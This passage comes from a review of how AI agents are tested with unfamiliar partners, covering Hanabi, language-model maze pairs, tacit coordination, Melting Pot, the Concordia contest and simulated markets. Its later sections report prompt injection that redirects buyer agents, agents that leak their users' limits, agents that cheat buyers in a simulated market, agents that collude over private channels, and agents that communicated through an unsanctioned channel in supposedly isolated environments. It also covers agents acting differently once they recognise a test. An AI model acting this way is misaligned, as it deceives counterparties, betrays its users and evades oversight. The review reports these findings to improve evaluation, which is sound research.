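The table has two weaknesses as evidence about cross-play. It covers many people but only seven agents besides the random bot, and only five of those have a same-method score, so a different selection of agents could change the correlations. The ratings also measure which agents people like rather than how many points people will earn with them. Ratings and scores agreed better in Overcooked, where Wang and colleagues found that people's rankings of the agents broadly matched the scores.

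### The recorded population and the next one

The main objection to human proxies is that they imitate the people in the recordings, who may differ from the people an agent will meet. The recorded games used to build the Hanabi proxies all follow the H-group conventions, a set of strategies that players on hanab.live learn but someone new to the game won't know.

The recordings also leave out many failures. Bard and colleagues noticed that online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which biases the data. The lowest score in the 101,096 two-player games is 1, so none scored zero. Their average score is 23.09, whereas the 2021 paper on human decision models reports an average of 17 for human pairs on the same website. The two averages must come from different selections of games, and a proxy built from one could be a much stronger partner than a proxy built from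 the other.

Dizdarević and colleagues reply that the recordings contain varied styles, because the H-group conventions are a collection of techniques that players mix according to their skill. Their proxies also use the whole history of a game and can respond when a partner plays unexpectedly. Arguably, every human trial has the same problem. People recruited from a board game club or a university mailing list are a narrow population too, and researchers can't bring back the same people in the same state to test next year's agent.

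Some evidence suggests that results carry over from one population to another. Off-belief learning scored higher than other-play with the hanab.live proxies, and it also received higher ratings from Siu and colleagues' participants, recruited mostly through a university laboratory and mailing lists. But one comparison of scores and one of ratings are too few to establish a general rule, and the two studies used different versions of other-play.

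The reply addresses the objection that the proxies all play alike, but it doesn't cover people who have never learned the recorded conventions, or people who change how they play. A proxy can react within a game, but it starts every game the same way, whereas a person who has lost twice to the same misunderstanding will probably try something else. A tester can measure the effect of unfamiliar conventions by having a few agents play with both the proxy and a small group of the intended users, then checking whether the gaps between the agents' scores stay about the same. The tester should repeat the check after release, because people who play with an agent every day may pick up its way of hinting, and earlier recordings won't include that change.

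## Language-model agents as the unfamiliar partners

Most partners in the tests described so far learned to play a single game or followed hand-written rules for playing it. An agent built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can join a new game after reading the rules. If the tester lets these agents talk, they may be able to agree on a convention during play. Different companies train their models on overlapping text, so their agents may share some conventions before they meet. The agents' behaviour also depends on the prompt (the written instructions they receive) and on the version of the model.

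### What takes the place of a training seed

Testers usually get independent partners by rerunning a training program with new random seeds, but they can't do that with a commercial language model. Hayler and colleagues instead treat each answer the model generates as equivalent to a training run. They test text agents, which read the current state of the game and choose each move, and code agents, which read the rules once and write a program that can play either role. Testers can pair two programs written by the same model or by different models.

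Two programs generated by one model are less independent than two separately trained agents, because both programs come from the same trained network. Chirra and colleagues start every run in a fresh session and word the prompt differently each time, so agents cannot rely on identical instructions. But the model is still the same, so measuring how much of the agreement comes from sharing it requires partners built on other models.

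### Solving a maze with half the map

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), a study from Microsoft Research and the Swiss university EPFL, tested 32 models on mazes that two agents had to solve by talking. The mazes were six-by-six grids in which the shortest route averaged seven to nine steps. Each agent received a copy with about half the cells hidden, and the two copies together showed the whole maze. The agents had up to 50 turns and could move one step at a time, and only if both agreed. The researchers prescribed no format for the conversation beyond a phrase to say on reaching the goal, so the agents had to work out how to refer to cells.

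Another language model then read the conversation and extracted the agreed route. Since agents may number cells in different ways, the grading program tried many coordinate systems and used the most favourable interpretation. The score is

(a − b) / a

where a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and b is the distance still to go from the pair's last valid position. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step maze scores 0.75. Wandering away from the goal can make the score negative.

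Each model also solved mazes alone, once with the full map and once with both half-maps, which gave it exactly the information that a pair has between them. Half the models were nearly perfect with the full map, and about a third did significantly worse with the two half-maps. Almost every model did even worse when paired with a copy of itself.

The drop varied a lot between models. Pairs of GPT-5 scored 0.99 and pairs of o3, another OpenAI model, scored 0.88. GPT-4.1-mini could solve mazes alone, but in pairs it averaged 0.39 and reached the goal by a valid route only 1 per cent of the time. The drop was especially large for distilled models, small models trained to imitate larger ones.

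Poor teamwork may not account for all of the drop. A model working alone wrote out a whole route and could then review it, whereas a pair carried out each move as soon as both agreed. The 50-turn limit explains little of the drop, because failed conversations rarely reached it.

One conversation between two copies of xAI's Grok 3 model shows how such pairs fail. The first agent wrote coordinates with the row first, and the second wrote them with the column first. Neither noticed the difference, because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) look the same either way. The cell to the right of the start was open, and the cell below it was a wall. In the transcript from Davidson and colleagues, the second agent reported the wall as (1,2). The first agent took this to mean the cell on the right and gave it up, although it could see that the cell was open. They then chose (2,1), which in the first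 agent's notation was the real wall.

Establishing this kind of shared understanding is called grounding. The researchers had language models label about 50 conversations from each of 53 pairings, recording whether the agents agreed on the start and goal, shared their maps and combined them. Pairings that did more grounding scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. Stronger models also do more grounding, but the association remained after the researchers controlled for model strength and family. The researchers did not randomly assign agents to ground or not, so the association does not establish that grounding raises scores.

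### Mixed pairs and speaking order

The researchers also paired different models and ran at least 50 games for each pairing. In the table, the stronger model is the one that scores higher when paired with a copy of itself.

| Stronger and weaker model | Stronger with its copy | Weaker with its copy | Mixed, stronger speaks first | Mixed, weaker speaks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
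| o3 and GPT-4.1-mini | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Grok-3-mini and GPT-4.1-mini | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

A strong partner usually helps, but the pair rarely does as well as two copies of the stronger model, even though that model can veto any bad move. In most of these pairings, the team does better when the stronger model sends the first message. When o3 went first, it proposed a coordinate system, gave the starting position and asked for the missing cells. When GPT-4.1-mini went first, it explained the map symbols but proposed no system for naming cells, and o3 partly copied its style, planning a few steps at a time instead of assembling the whole map.

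An agent's score with a copy of itself can be a poor predictor of its score with unfamiliar partners. Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 0.48 with its copy but 0.86 when paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Gemini opening the conversation. That is higher than either model scored with its own copy. Grading errors explain some of Claude's low score, because two Claude agents sometimes split up to explore and the grading program couldn't track them.

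Davidson and colleagues also suggest that models work better with partners from their own family. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.61 to 0.71 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on which model spoke first, and about 0.35 with GPT-4.1. This is weak evidence because Gemini 2.5 Flash also scored higher than GPT-4.1 when each was paired with a copy of itself (0.76 against 0.55), so it may just be the better partner.

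The effect of speaking order led the researchers to a remedy they call relay inference, in which a strong model sends the opening message and a weaker, cheaper model then takes over. A single message from o3 substantially improved the results of both GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The message could not have contained the solution, because o3 had seen only half the map. Bringing in o3 later to help two weak agents worked less well the longer the two had been talking.

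A firm can use this remedy only when its own agent speaks first. A tester should therefore run every pairing in both orders and report the scores separately. o3 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 in one order and 0.62 in the other, a difference that an average of 0.70 would hide. These scores are for 2025 models, and GPT-5 had already almost closed the gap on these small mazes, so the scores are weak evidence of how large the gap is today.

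### Games without conversation

Hayler and colleagues tested agents in nine very small games without letting them talk. The game they studied most is a version of the cat-and-dog guessing game in which a light is the free signal and a wall replaces the curtain. A guess still wins or loses 10 points, and the best plan with a stranger is again to remove the wall and take a certain 5 points. The researchers explained cross-play in the prompt and asked the agents to do well in it.

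Text agents averaged well below 5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on for a cat, and this code worked when its partner was a copy of itself. In a game with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that the code was arbitrary but used it anyway to avoid the penalty for the wall. GPT-5.2 decided that a light naturally meant a dog and guessed wrong.

The researchers also gave each model the same situation 100 times. Several large models turned on the light no matter which animal they saw, so the signal carried no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed the wall, and as the second player they usually quit rather than guess from an unexplained light. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often with more reasoning, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

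Small changes to the prompt also affected the agents' choices. When the researchers replaced "light on" and "light off" with red and blue lights, GPT models removed the wall more often, although the payoffs were the same. The agents did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2's rate of removing the wall fell from about 75 per cent to about 5 per cent, and the rest of the time it always turned the light on. An agent that consistently treated the same code as the natural one could have earned 10 points with its copy, but GPT-5.2 was not consistent.

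Code agents relied heavily on the order of labels, which sometimes worked. In one game, programs from different models all matched A with 1 and C with 2, which gave nearly perfect cross-play scores. Traditional zero-shot methods can't use the meaning of labels and would have produced a safer choice with a lower payoff. But in a version where the reverse matching paid more, some programs followed the alphabet and others followed the payoff, so scores fell. In a variant of the lever game, one lever had a slightly higher payoff, but a big red arrow pointed at another. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher payoff.

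Hayler and colleagues then gave agents a short instruction, which they call a coordination-friendly definition, to avoid any code or division of roles that could equally well be reversed. With this instruction, text agents consistently removed the wall. It also reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five for GPT-5.2. In games that reward forming a convention during play, however, the instruction made agents so cautious that they kept taking the safe option.

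The proposal assumes that developers on both sides adopt the instruction. In the cat-and-dog game, the instruction helps even if only the first player has it, because the second player can see the animal once the wall is gone. But when agents have to take compatible roles, caution by only one of them may not be enough.

### Agreeing on an obvious answer

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) found much better results with focal points. They gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Players could not communicate. For example, a player might choose one of five times of the week and earn points only if a partner chose the same one.

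If m_j of n players choose option j, the chance that two players drawn at random have chosen the same option is

Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The researchers multiply this by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1. These are the scores when players were asked to coordinate:

| Questions | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

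Each model column covers one family, either Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. When the researchers pooled seven models from three families, the models remained competitive with people in Amsterdam but fell clearly behind them in Nottingham. In the text, the researchers also describe people as ahead of single model families in Nottingham, but this doesn't fit Llama's figure of 2.50, so that comparison is uncertain.

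The models did worst where people shared a strong sense of which choice was obvious. When asked to coordinate on a prize, people overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33, while the models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. From a list of years, people tended to choose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number. Models also often picked whichever option came first, which doesn't help if the partner sees the list in a different order. Longer reasoning did not improve coordination and often still ended with the model picking the first option.

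Two groups can each agree well among themselves and still disagree with each other. When the researchers combined people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, an OpenAI model, the coordination score was 0.54 lower than for people alone in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham. Telling the model to answer as someone from the participants' city reduced the drops to 0.09 and 0.49. This prompt works only if the tester knows who the partner is, and a prompt naming one city would not suit most users of a deployed agent.

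### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the difference between these studies comes from how they score agreement. On a question with five options, a score of 2.50 means that two players match half the time. That is good compared with the 20 per cent they would get by chance. Now suppose two players in the cat-and-dog game hold the same code with probability c, and the second player always guesses. Their expected score is

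10c − 10(1 − c) = 20c − 10

If they agree half the time, they average zero points. They need to agree more than 75 per cent of the time to beat the 5 points from removing the wall. A level of agreement that looks impressive in one study can therefore be too low in the other.

The tasks also require different skills. The multiple-choice questions concern familiar things such as prizes and holiday destinations, and a wrong guess carries no penalty, so looking for the most obvious answer is always right. In the cat-and-dog game, neither code is obvious, and a good player has to notice this and give up some reward to avoid the problem. The choice of baseline also matters, because Aharon and colleagues compare the models with people, who also find the multiple-choice questions hard, while Hayler and colleagues compare them with the best possible policy.

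Together, the results suggest that these models share many useful associations but judge badly when to rely on them. Whether shared associations or good judgment matters more depends on the consequences of a mismatch. Shared associations may be enough when two agents that fail to meet can try again. But if a misread signal would make two delivery robots collide, it is more important that the agent takes the safe option when it has one.

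### Newer agents that test their own programs

Language-model agents have improved quickly. Chirra and colleagues note that earlier agents with specially built support software scored 13.33 and 17.5 points in two-player Hanabi, while their own agents, using ordinary coding tools, scored up to 21.93 in self-play. These coding agents have up to two hours to write a program, test it in simulated games with a copy of itself, and revise it. They are told to write a policy that will work with independently written partners. The finished program plays without further calls to the language model.

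The table shows cross-play scores in three OvercookedV2 kitchens. The coding agents' partners are other programs by the same model.

| Kitchen | Best of four earlier methods | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook, simple | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation, simple | 6 | 155 | 172 |

The programs also worked well with programs from other companies' models. In every version of OvercookedV2 and Yokai that the researchers tested, pairs of programs from different models scored higher than agents made by the best earlier method did with partners made by the same method. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 made the best mixed pair. Memorised solutions probably don't explain these scores, because GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six standard kitchens and the agents also did well together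 in two new kitchens that the researchers designed.

This is strong evidence that current models can write compatible policies for these games. It doesn't overturn the earlier results, because the models, the tools and the games all changed at once. Weaker models still did worse with the same tools, and a further experiment suggested that repeated revision was essential. Chirra and colleagues did not rerun the nine small games, so we can't tell from their study whether the newest models would overcome the limit found in them. Their agents also didn't talk with a partner, unlike those in the mazes.

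The instructions mattered a great deal. When the researchers asked for the highest self-play score instead, stronger models got better at playing with their own copies, but the gap between self-play and cross-play grew. A capable model can therefore produce either a compatible partner or a very specialised one. In this study's mixed pairs, all the developers had asked for compatibility, but a firm whose agent meets someone else's can't assume that the other developer did the same.

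Agents can also learn conventions from text, without practising with anyone who uses them. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.87 when playing Hanabi with a bot that follows a set of human conventions. Given a written description of those conventions, it scored 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. Testers should therefore state which conventions each agent has read, since a partner is no longer completely unfamiliar to an agent that has read its conventions.

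### Mixed teams in a longer game

Agents may coordinate well for a few moves and then lose track of a shared plan. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a survival game called ALEM to test this. Teams of three explore, trade, build and fight. Some tasks require several agents to act at the same moment, and others require one agent to start a job and another to finish it within a short time. The game gives separate scores for these joint tasks and for ordinary progress, each as a percentage of the maximum.

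The researchers first tested 13 models in teams of identical agents. On the hardest setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13.8 per cent for ordinary progress and 17.5 per cent for coordination. GPT-5.4 scored 11.8 per cent for ordinary progress but only 4.2 per cent for coordination. When teammates could not exchange messages, Gemini's coordination score fell to 5.3 per cent, while its ordinary progress fell only slightly.

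They then tried six mixed teams and compared each with the average score of its three models in teams of identical models. All six scored 1.3 to 6.9 percentage points lower on coordination, while ordinary progress rose by 1.1 points on average. Coordination also depended on which model played which role. A team of Gemini and two of Google's smaller Gemma models scored 5.0 per cent for coordination with Gemini as the warrior, and 8.6 per cent when the roles were rotated so that Gemini was the miner. Those three models averaged 11.9 per cent in teams of identical models.

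The six losses out of six are weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because several of the teams share the same models and two contain exactly the same three in different roles. The comparison also puts mixed teams at a disadvantage. If a task needs all three agents at once, the weakest may determine how often the team succeeds, and the team will then score below the average of its members even if they all share the same conventions. Tessera and colleagues treat these results as initial evidence.

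### Partners built on the same base model

A tester could write 20 prompts for one language model, give each version a different name and report results with 20 unfamiliar partners. The versions may share so many habits that the result is weak evidence of how an agent would perform with partners built on anything else.

A standard formula from statistics shows how much this matters. If the agent's scores with n partners all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is only as precise as an average over

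n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent partners. With 20 partners and a correlation of 0.5, that is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. If the tester instead uses four unrelated base models with five prompts each, and the correlation of 0.5 applies only within each model, the 20 partners are worth nearly seven independent ones. The correlation here is invented for the example, and a tester would have to estimate the real one from the results.

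Some evidence suggests that such partners resemble each other. Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family agreed with each other more than models from different families did. In the mazes, the odds of a disagreement were about 40 per cent lower for two copies of the same model than for two different models. But sharing a base model doesn't guarantee that agents will coordinate. GPT-5.2, for example, failed to coordinate with its own copy.

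Different companies' models may be correlated too, because they learned from much of the same text. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that this shared knowledge may help their agents coordinate. That is fair, because people also rely on shared knowledge when they work with strangers. But the score could fall when a new model becomes popular or a provider updates an old one. As with other sources of partners, a tester can check for this weakness by holding out one model family for the final test. The tester should also report the exact version and prompt of every partner.

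### When an agent can tell that it is in a test

An agent that recognises it is being tested may behave differently than it does in ordinary use. It might explain itself more carefully or be more patient with a confused partner. The test score would then overstate how well it coordinates in deployment, and adding more partners or games would not correct the error.

The experiments in this section did little to hide that they were tests. The maze prompt described a timed game whose results would go on a leader board. Hayler and colleagues explained the scoring system and asked for high cross-play scores. Such prompts are reasonable for finding out what agents can do, but they don't show whether agents would coordinate as carefully without being asked. GPT-5.2's reaction to being told that its partner was a copy shows how much one sentence about the situation can change behaviour. But that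 sentence described the partner, so the result isn't direct evidence of how recognising a test affects agents.

Researchers could measure the effect by giving agents the same joint task once as an announced test and once as part of ordinary work, with the same partners and information. For example, two coding agents could each receive half the files for a routine repair. A large difference between the scores would suggest that the announced test is a poor guide to normal behaviour. A small difference is harder to interpret, because the agents may have recognised both versions as tests.

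Monitoring an agent after release can catch what such a comparison misses. According to *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, safety increasingly depends on monitoring systems in use and investigating incidents, as well as auditing models before deployment. An agent's operators could check whether the misunderstandings in its real conversations with other agents are similar in kind and frequency to those in the test.

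## Partners that do not share the agent's goal

Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination both assume that an agent and its partners earn the same reward. Recent work keeps this assumption. For example, Yang and colleagues (2026) define a single reward for both players even in a test game taken from Melting Pot, a suite in which players' goals usually differ. Once deployed, an agent often meets others that act for somebody else. A buyer's agent tries to get a low price and a seller's agent a high one, although both usually do better with a deal than without one. Researchers call this a mixed-motive setting because the agents' goals only partly overlap.

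### How an accommodating agent loses

Suppose agents from two firms work on a joint project, and each can share its data or withhold it. Each cell lists the ego agent's payoff first and the partner's second.

| | Partner shares | Partner withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Ego agent shares | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ego agent withholds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both agents receive the total, sharing is always best. It earns 6 points instead of 5 when the partner shares, and 5 instead of 2 when the partner withholds. An agent trained with this reward learns to share with everyone. A partner that cares only about its own payoff will then withhold, because that earns it 5 instead of 3, and the ego agent gets nothing. A tester who scored the team's total would miss this loss, because no agent can reach a total above 5 with that partner, and the ego agent's normalised return is therefore 1.0, the maximum.

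Scoring only the ego agent's own payoff has the opposite fault. The best response to a partner that always shares is to take its data and share nothing back, which earns 5. An agent that does this has a normalised return of 1.0, while one that shares has a return of 3/5, or 0.60.

Repeated play gives the partner a chance to retaliate. The next table shows the ego agent's payoff over ten rounds. A copying player shares in the first round and then repeats the other player's previous move.

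| Ego agent | Partner always shares | Partner copies | Partner always withholds | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always shares | 30 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Always withholds | 50 | 14 | 10 | 24.7 |
| Copies | 30 | 30 | 9 | 23 |

An agent that exploits its partners can appear skilled when enough of the pool never retaliates. The agent that always withholds has the highest mean, but its mean falls to 12.7 if the tester replaces the partner that always shares with a second copying partner. The copying agent then leads with 23.

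### Melting Pot

Melting Pot tests agents in groups where each player has its own reward. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car maker that doesn't know whether its self-driving cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, so the cars need to cope with both.

A test scenario combines a game, called a substrate, with a background population of agents that the tested agents have never met. The tested agents, called the focal population, can practise in the game as much as they like, but only with one another. In the game Clean Up, for example, players earn rewards by picking berries, but the berries stop growing if the river gets too dirty. Someone has to stop picking to clean the river, and each player would prefer that another player do it.

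Melting Pot's designers train the background agents by rewarding them for chosen events in the game, and then combine the learned behaviours with simple code. One background agent in the game Clean Up cleans only while others are cleaning. The first version of Melting Pot had 21 games and about 85 scenarios, with two to sixteen players. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios, and added games in which players have different roles. Most of the scenarios are mixed-motive, meaning that the players' interests partly align and partly conflict.

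The score is the focal per-capita return:

(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_m) / m

where R₁ to R_m are the returns of the m focal players. Background players' returns don't count. Agapiou and colleagues explain that the total for all players would be useless in some of the games, because in a purely competitive game it is always zero.

In resident mode, focal players outnumber background players, and the scenario usually tests whether the focal players keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar players are present. In visitor mode, focal players are the minority, and the scenario often tests whether a newcomer can learn the majority's customs. The same agents can rank differently in the two modes. Suppose eight players use the data-sharing payoffs above, each focal player meets one other player at random, and background players always share.

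| Focal agents | Resident mode, seven focal players | Visitor mode, one focal player |
|---|---|---|
| Always share | 3 | 3 |
| Always withhold | 1.57 | 5 |

In resident mode, agents that withhold mostly hurt one another, which lowers their average return. A lone visitor that withholds hurts only background players, whose losses don't affect the score. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring the background players' average return, as a possible sign of how the agents would affect people.

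Their results show the danger of training agents only to cooperate. They trained agents with three learning methods, rewarding each agent for its own return, and trained "prosocial" versions on the group's average return. In two games that require coordination, prosocial versions of two of the methods did about as well in training as the ordinary versions but scored closer to random play in the test scenarios. The prosocial agents had learned only to cooperate, so uncooperative players could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random play, and background players usually earned more when they met prosocial agents.

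Leibo and colleagues set the top of the scoring scale with "exploiters", agents trained on each test scenario to maximise their own return. An exploiter is a best response calculated for one side, and it does not always score highest. In Clean Up and one of the apple-harvesting games, the exploiters failed because they acted selfishly. *Beyond the high score* (2025) reports that a later Melting Pot contest based its scale on the range of earlier baseline scores instead, so an entry could score above 1 or below 0.

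### The Concordia contest

The Concordia contest, held in late 2024, applied the same approach to language-model agents. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. The agents described their intended actions in ordinary language, and another language model, the Game Master, determined what happened.

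Contestants prepared with five kinds of situation:

- friends choosing a pub when each has a favourite
- merchants haggling over fruit
- workers deciding whether to strike
- two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders
- reality show contestants playing games that tempt them to betray one another.

The final test changed the time, place and number of players, and introduced characters the contestants had not seen. An agent might have to persuade a stubborn character, or work with one who cooperates only if others do. Every agent ran on the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the agents differed only in the code and prompts around it.

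To avoid rewarding exploitation, the organisers chose situations in which an agent does well for itself only by finding gains for both sides. They also included some uncooperative characters in the final test to check that agents could avoid being exploited. The agent's own return is a reasonable measure of cooperation only in situations like these. In a deployment that rewards cheating, an agent could do well without cooperating.

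Smith and colleagues ranked the agents mainly by Elo rating, a system from chess. An agent's rating rises when it beats another, and rises more if its opponent is highly rated. They chose Elo because the situations had randomised settings, which made raw scores hard to compare. After the first phase, the leading agent was rated 1588 and a simple baseline called the rational agent was rated 1477. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 111 points means the leader should beat the baseline about 65 per cent of the time.

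The top five entries and the baseline then played with one another. The first-phase leader finished last on Elo, below the baseline, and the agent that had been fourth came first. Three other ranking methods also put that agent first, but placed the former leader fourth of the six. Doing well with the organisers' characters evidently did not mean that an agent would do well with other strong entries.

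Across all the situations, agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five did significantly better than the baseline. Average scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in situations that called for skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. These results come from a small 2024 model in 14 test scenarios, so they are a poor guide to how well current models cooperate. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher in the practice phase, which suggests they had fitted the agents to the practice situations.

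### Agents that buy and sell

Markets are a natural place to test agents with different principals (the people or firms they act for). Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, question the businesses' agents and pay. A customer's score is

value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items.

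When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total for customers. But all the models tended to accept the first proposal they received, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and market. They almost never chose the third. A business could therefore gain more by answering quickly than by offering a better deal.

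Microsoft followed this in 2026 with a test of how much an agent gets for its user. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, an agent either bargains with a seller or arranges a meeting with somebody who prefers different times. For a purchase, the outcome score is

(buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

If the buyer will pay up to $100 and the seller will accept $60, a price of $95 saves the buyer $5 out of a possible $40, which gives a score of 0.125. The four models tested almost always reached a deal, but all scored close to zero in bargaining. They did better at scheduling, although the average outcome still favoured the other side. Instructions to defend the user's interests raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.21 in scheduling and 0.12 in bargaining, but made almost no difference to GPT-4.1's.

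Microsoft also scores the process by comparing each step with what a competent representative would do. This separates two kinds of failure that an outcome score alone would not. GPT-4.1 did badly on both process and outcome in 95 per cent of the bargaining tasks. The other three models bargained diligently but still got a poor price in roughly 90 per cent of tasks.

The outcome score counts only the user's share of the gain, so an agent that takes the entire gain scores 1 and leaves the other person with nothing. If two copies of an agent bargain with each other and always reach a deal, their scores add up to 1 and average 0.5, however skilful they are. The score therefore measures bargaining power and can't show whether the agents found a better deal for both. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) uses this kind of score as a training reward, which teaches an agent to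 take as much as it can without losing the deal.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings, with $100 each to spend. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The researchers also ran three parallel markets in which no goods were exchanged. In two of these, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12.

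People did not seem to notice the difference, rating deals by the two models as equally fair (4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral). Of the 28 volunteers who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in three. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an agent has represented somebody well, although a survey this small could easily miss a modest preference.

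### Manipulation by the other side

A counterparty may also try to trick the agent. Bansal and colleagues let one business in three use fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or prompt injection (instructions to the customer's agent hidden in ordinary text). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most tactics, though a strong prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B often sent every payment to the dishonest business when it used prompt injection.

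*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) reports similar variation among 17 models that bargained for a user.

| What the agent did | Lowest rate for any model | Highest rate for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Followed an instruction planted in the counterparty's message | 5% | 57% |
| Revealed a fact or limit when asked under a pretext | 2% | 56% |
| Told the counterparty the user's limit | 2% | 80% |
| Broke the user's limit | 1% | 26% |

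Each of the first two rates covers only the games in which the counterparty tried that tactic. In 16 of the 17 models, agents revealed the limit more often than they broke it, and a seller who knows a buyer's limit has little reason to accept less. Depending on the model, agents represented their users faithfully in 6 to 75 per cent of games. A careful agent with hand-written rules did so in 92 per cent, so the task was possible.

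The agent under test can also be the one that cheats. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated a second-hand market with 100 agents. They ran the market for 30 simulated days with one language model, saved the market's state, replaced the model behind 20 of the agents, and ran it for another week. The new model took over those agents' belongings and trading history. Every tested model therefore started from the same position with the same 80 other traders, much as each candidate joins the same teams in Stone and colleagues' procedure. There were 45 runs, one for each combination of five tested models, three starting markets and three sets of instructions.

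Under ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. In 15.4 per cent of the tested sellers' agreed deals, both sides confirmed completion although the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller had claimed. When the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4 per cent on average and 55.5 per cent for GPT-5.4. Average weekly earnings per agent rose from $20 to $33, mostly from selling items the agents never had, so a test that measured only earnings would have shown an improvement.

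Whether cheating is profitable depends partly on the rules the tester sets for the market. Wang, Shi and colleagues chose not to have the platform reserve an item once a seller accepted an offer, just as in real markets where people arrange sales by message. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) sets its payoffs so that deceiving buyers is the most profitable choice when nobody enforces honesty, and a losing one when somebody does. The same agent could look ruthless without enforcement and honest with it, so a tester should use the enforcement rules of the market where the agent will work.

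### Partners that work together

Partners may also coordinate with each other without the ego agent knowing. *SCARCE* (2026), a study of groups of coding agents, describes agents that used private channels to trade concessions. Some prevented two others from coordinating by telling each a different story at the same time. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, August 2026) summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. The investigation found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in supposedly isolated computing environments had communicated through an unsanctioned channel.

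A test that pairs the ego agent with one partner at a time can't reveal the effects of such an alliance. Three sellers might each bargain normally when alone, but agree not to go below $90 when the same buyer approaches all three. Putting several partners in one game helps only if the tester includes groups that already work together. Suppose a tenth of all partners belong to one alliance. If a tester draws three partners independently, the chance that all three belong to it is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If members of the alliance always appear in threes in deployment, the chance there is one in ten. The share of alliance members is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough for the test pool to match the individual partners an agent will meet.

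Melting Pot draws its background players independently, so a prearranged alliance would appear reliably only if the designers built one into the background population, which they could do by drawing whole groups instead of individuals. The tester could then compare the ego agent's return when the same partners have a private channel and when they don't.

### Who chooses the partners and their goals

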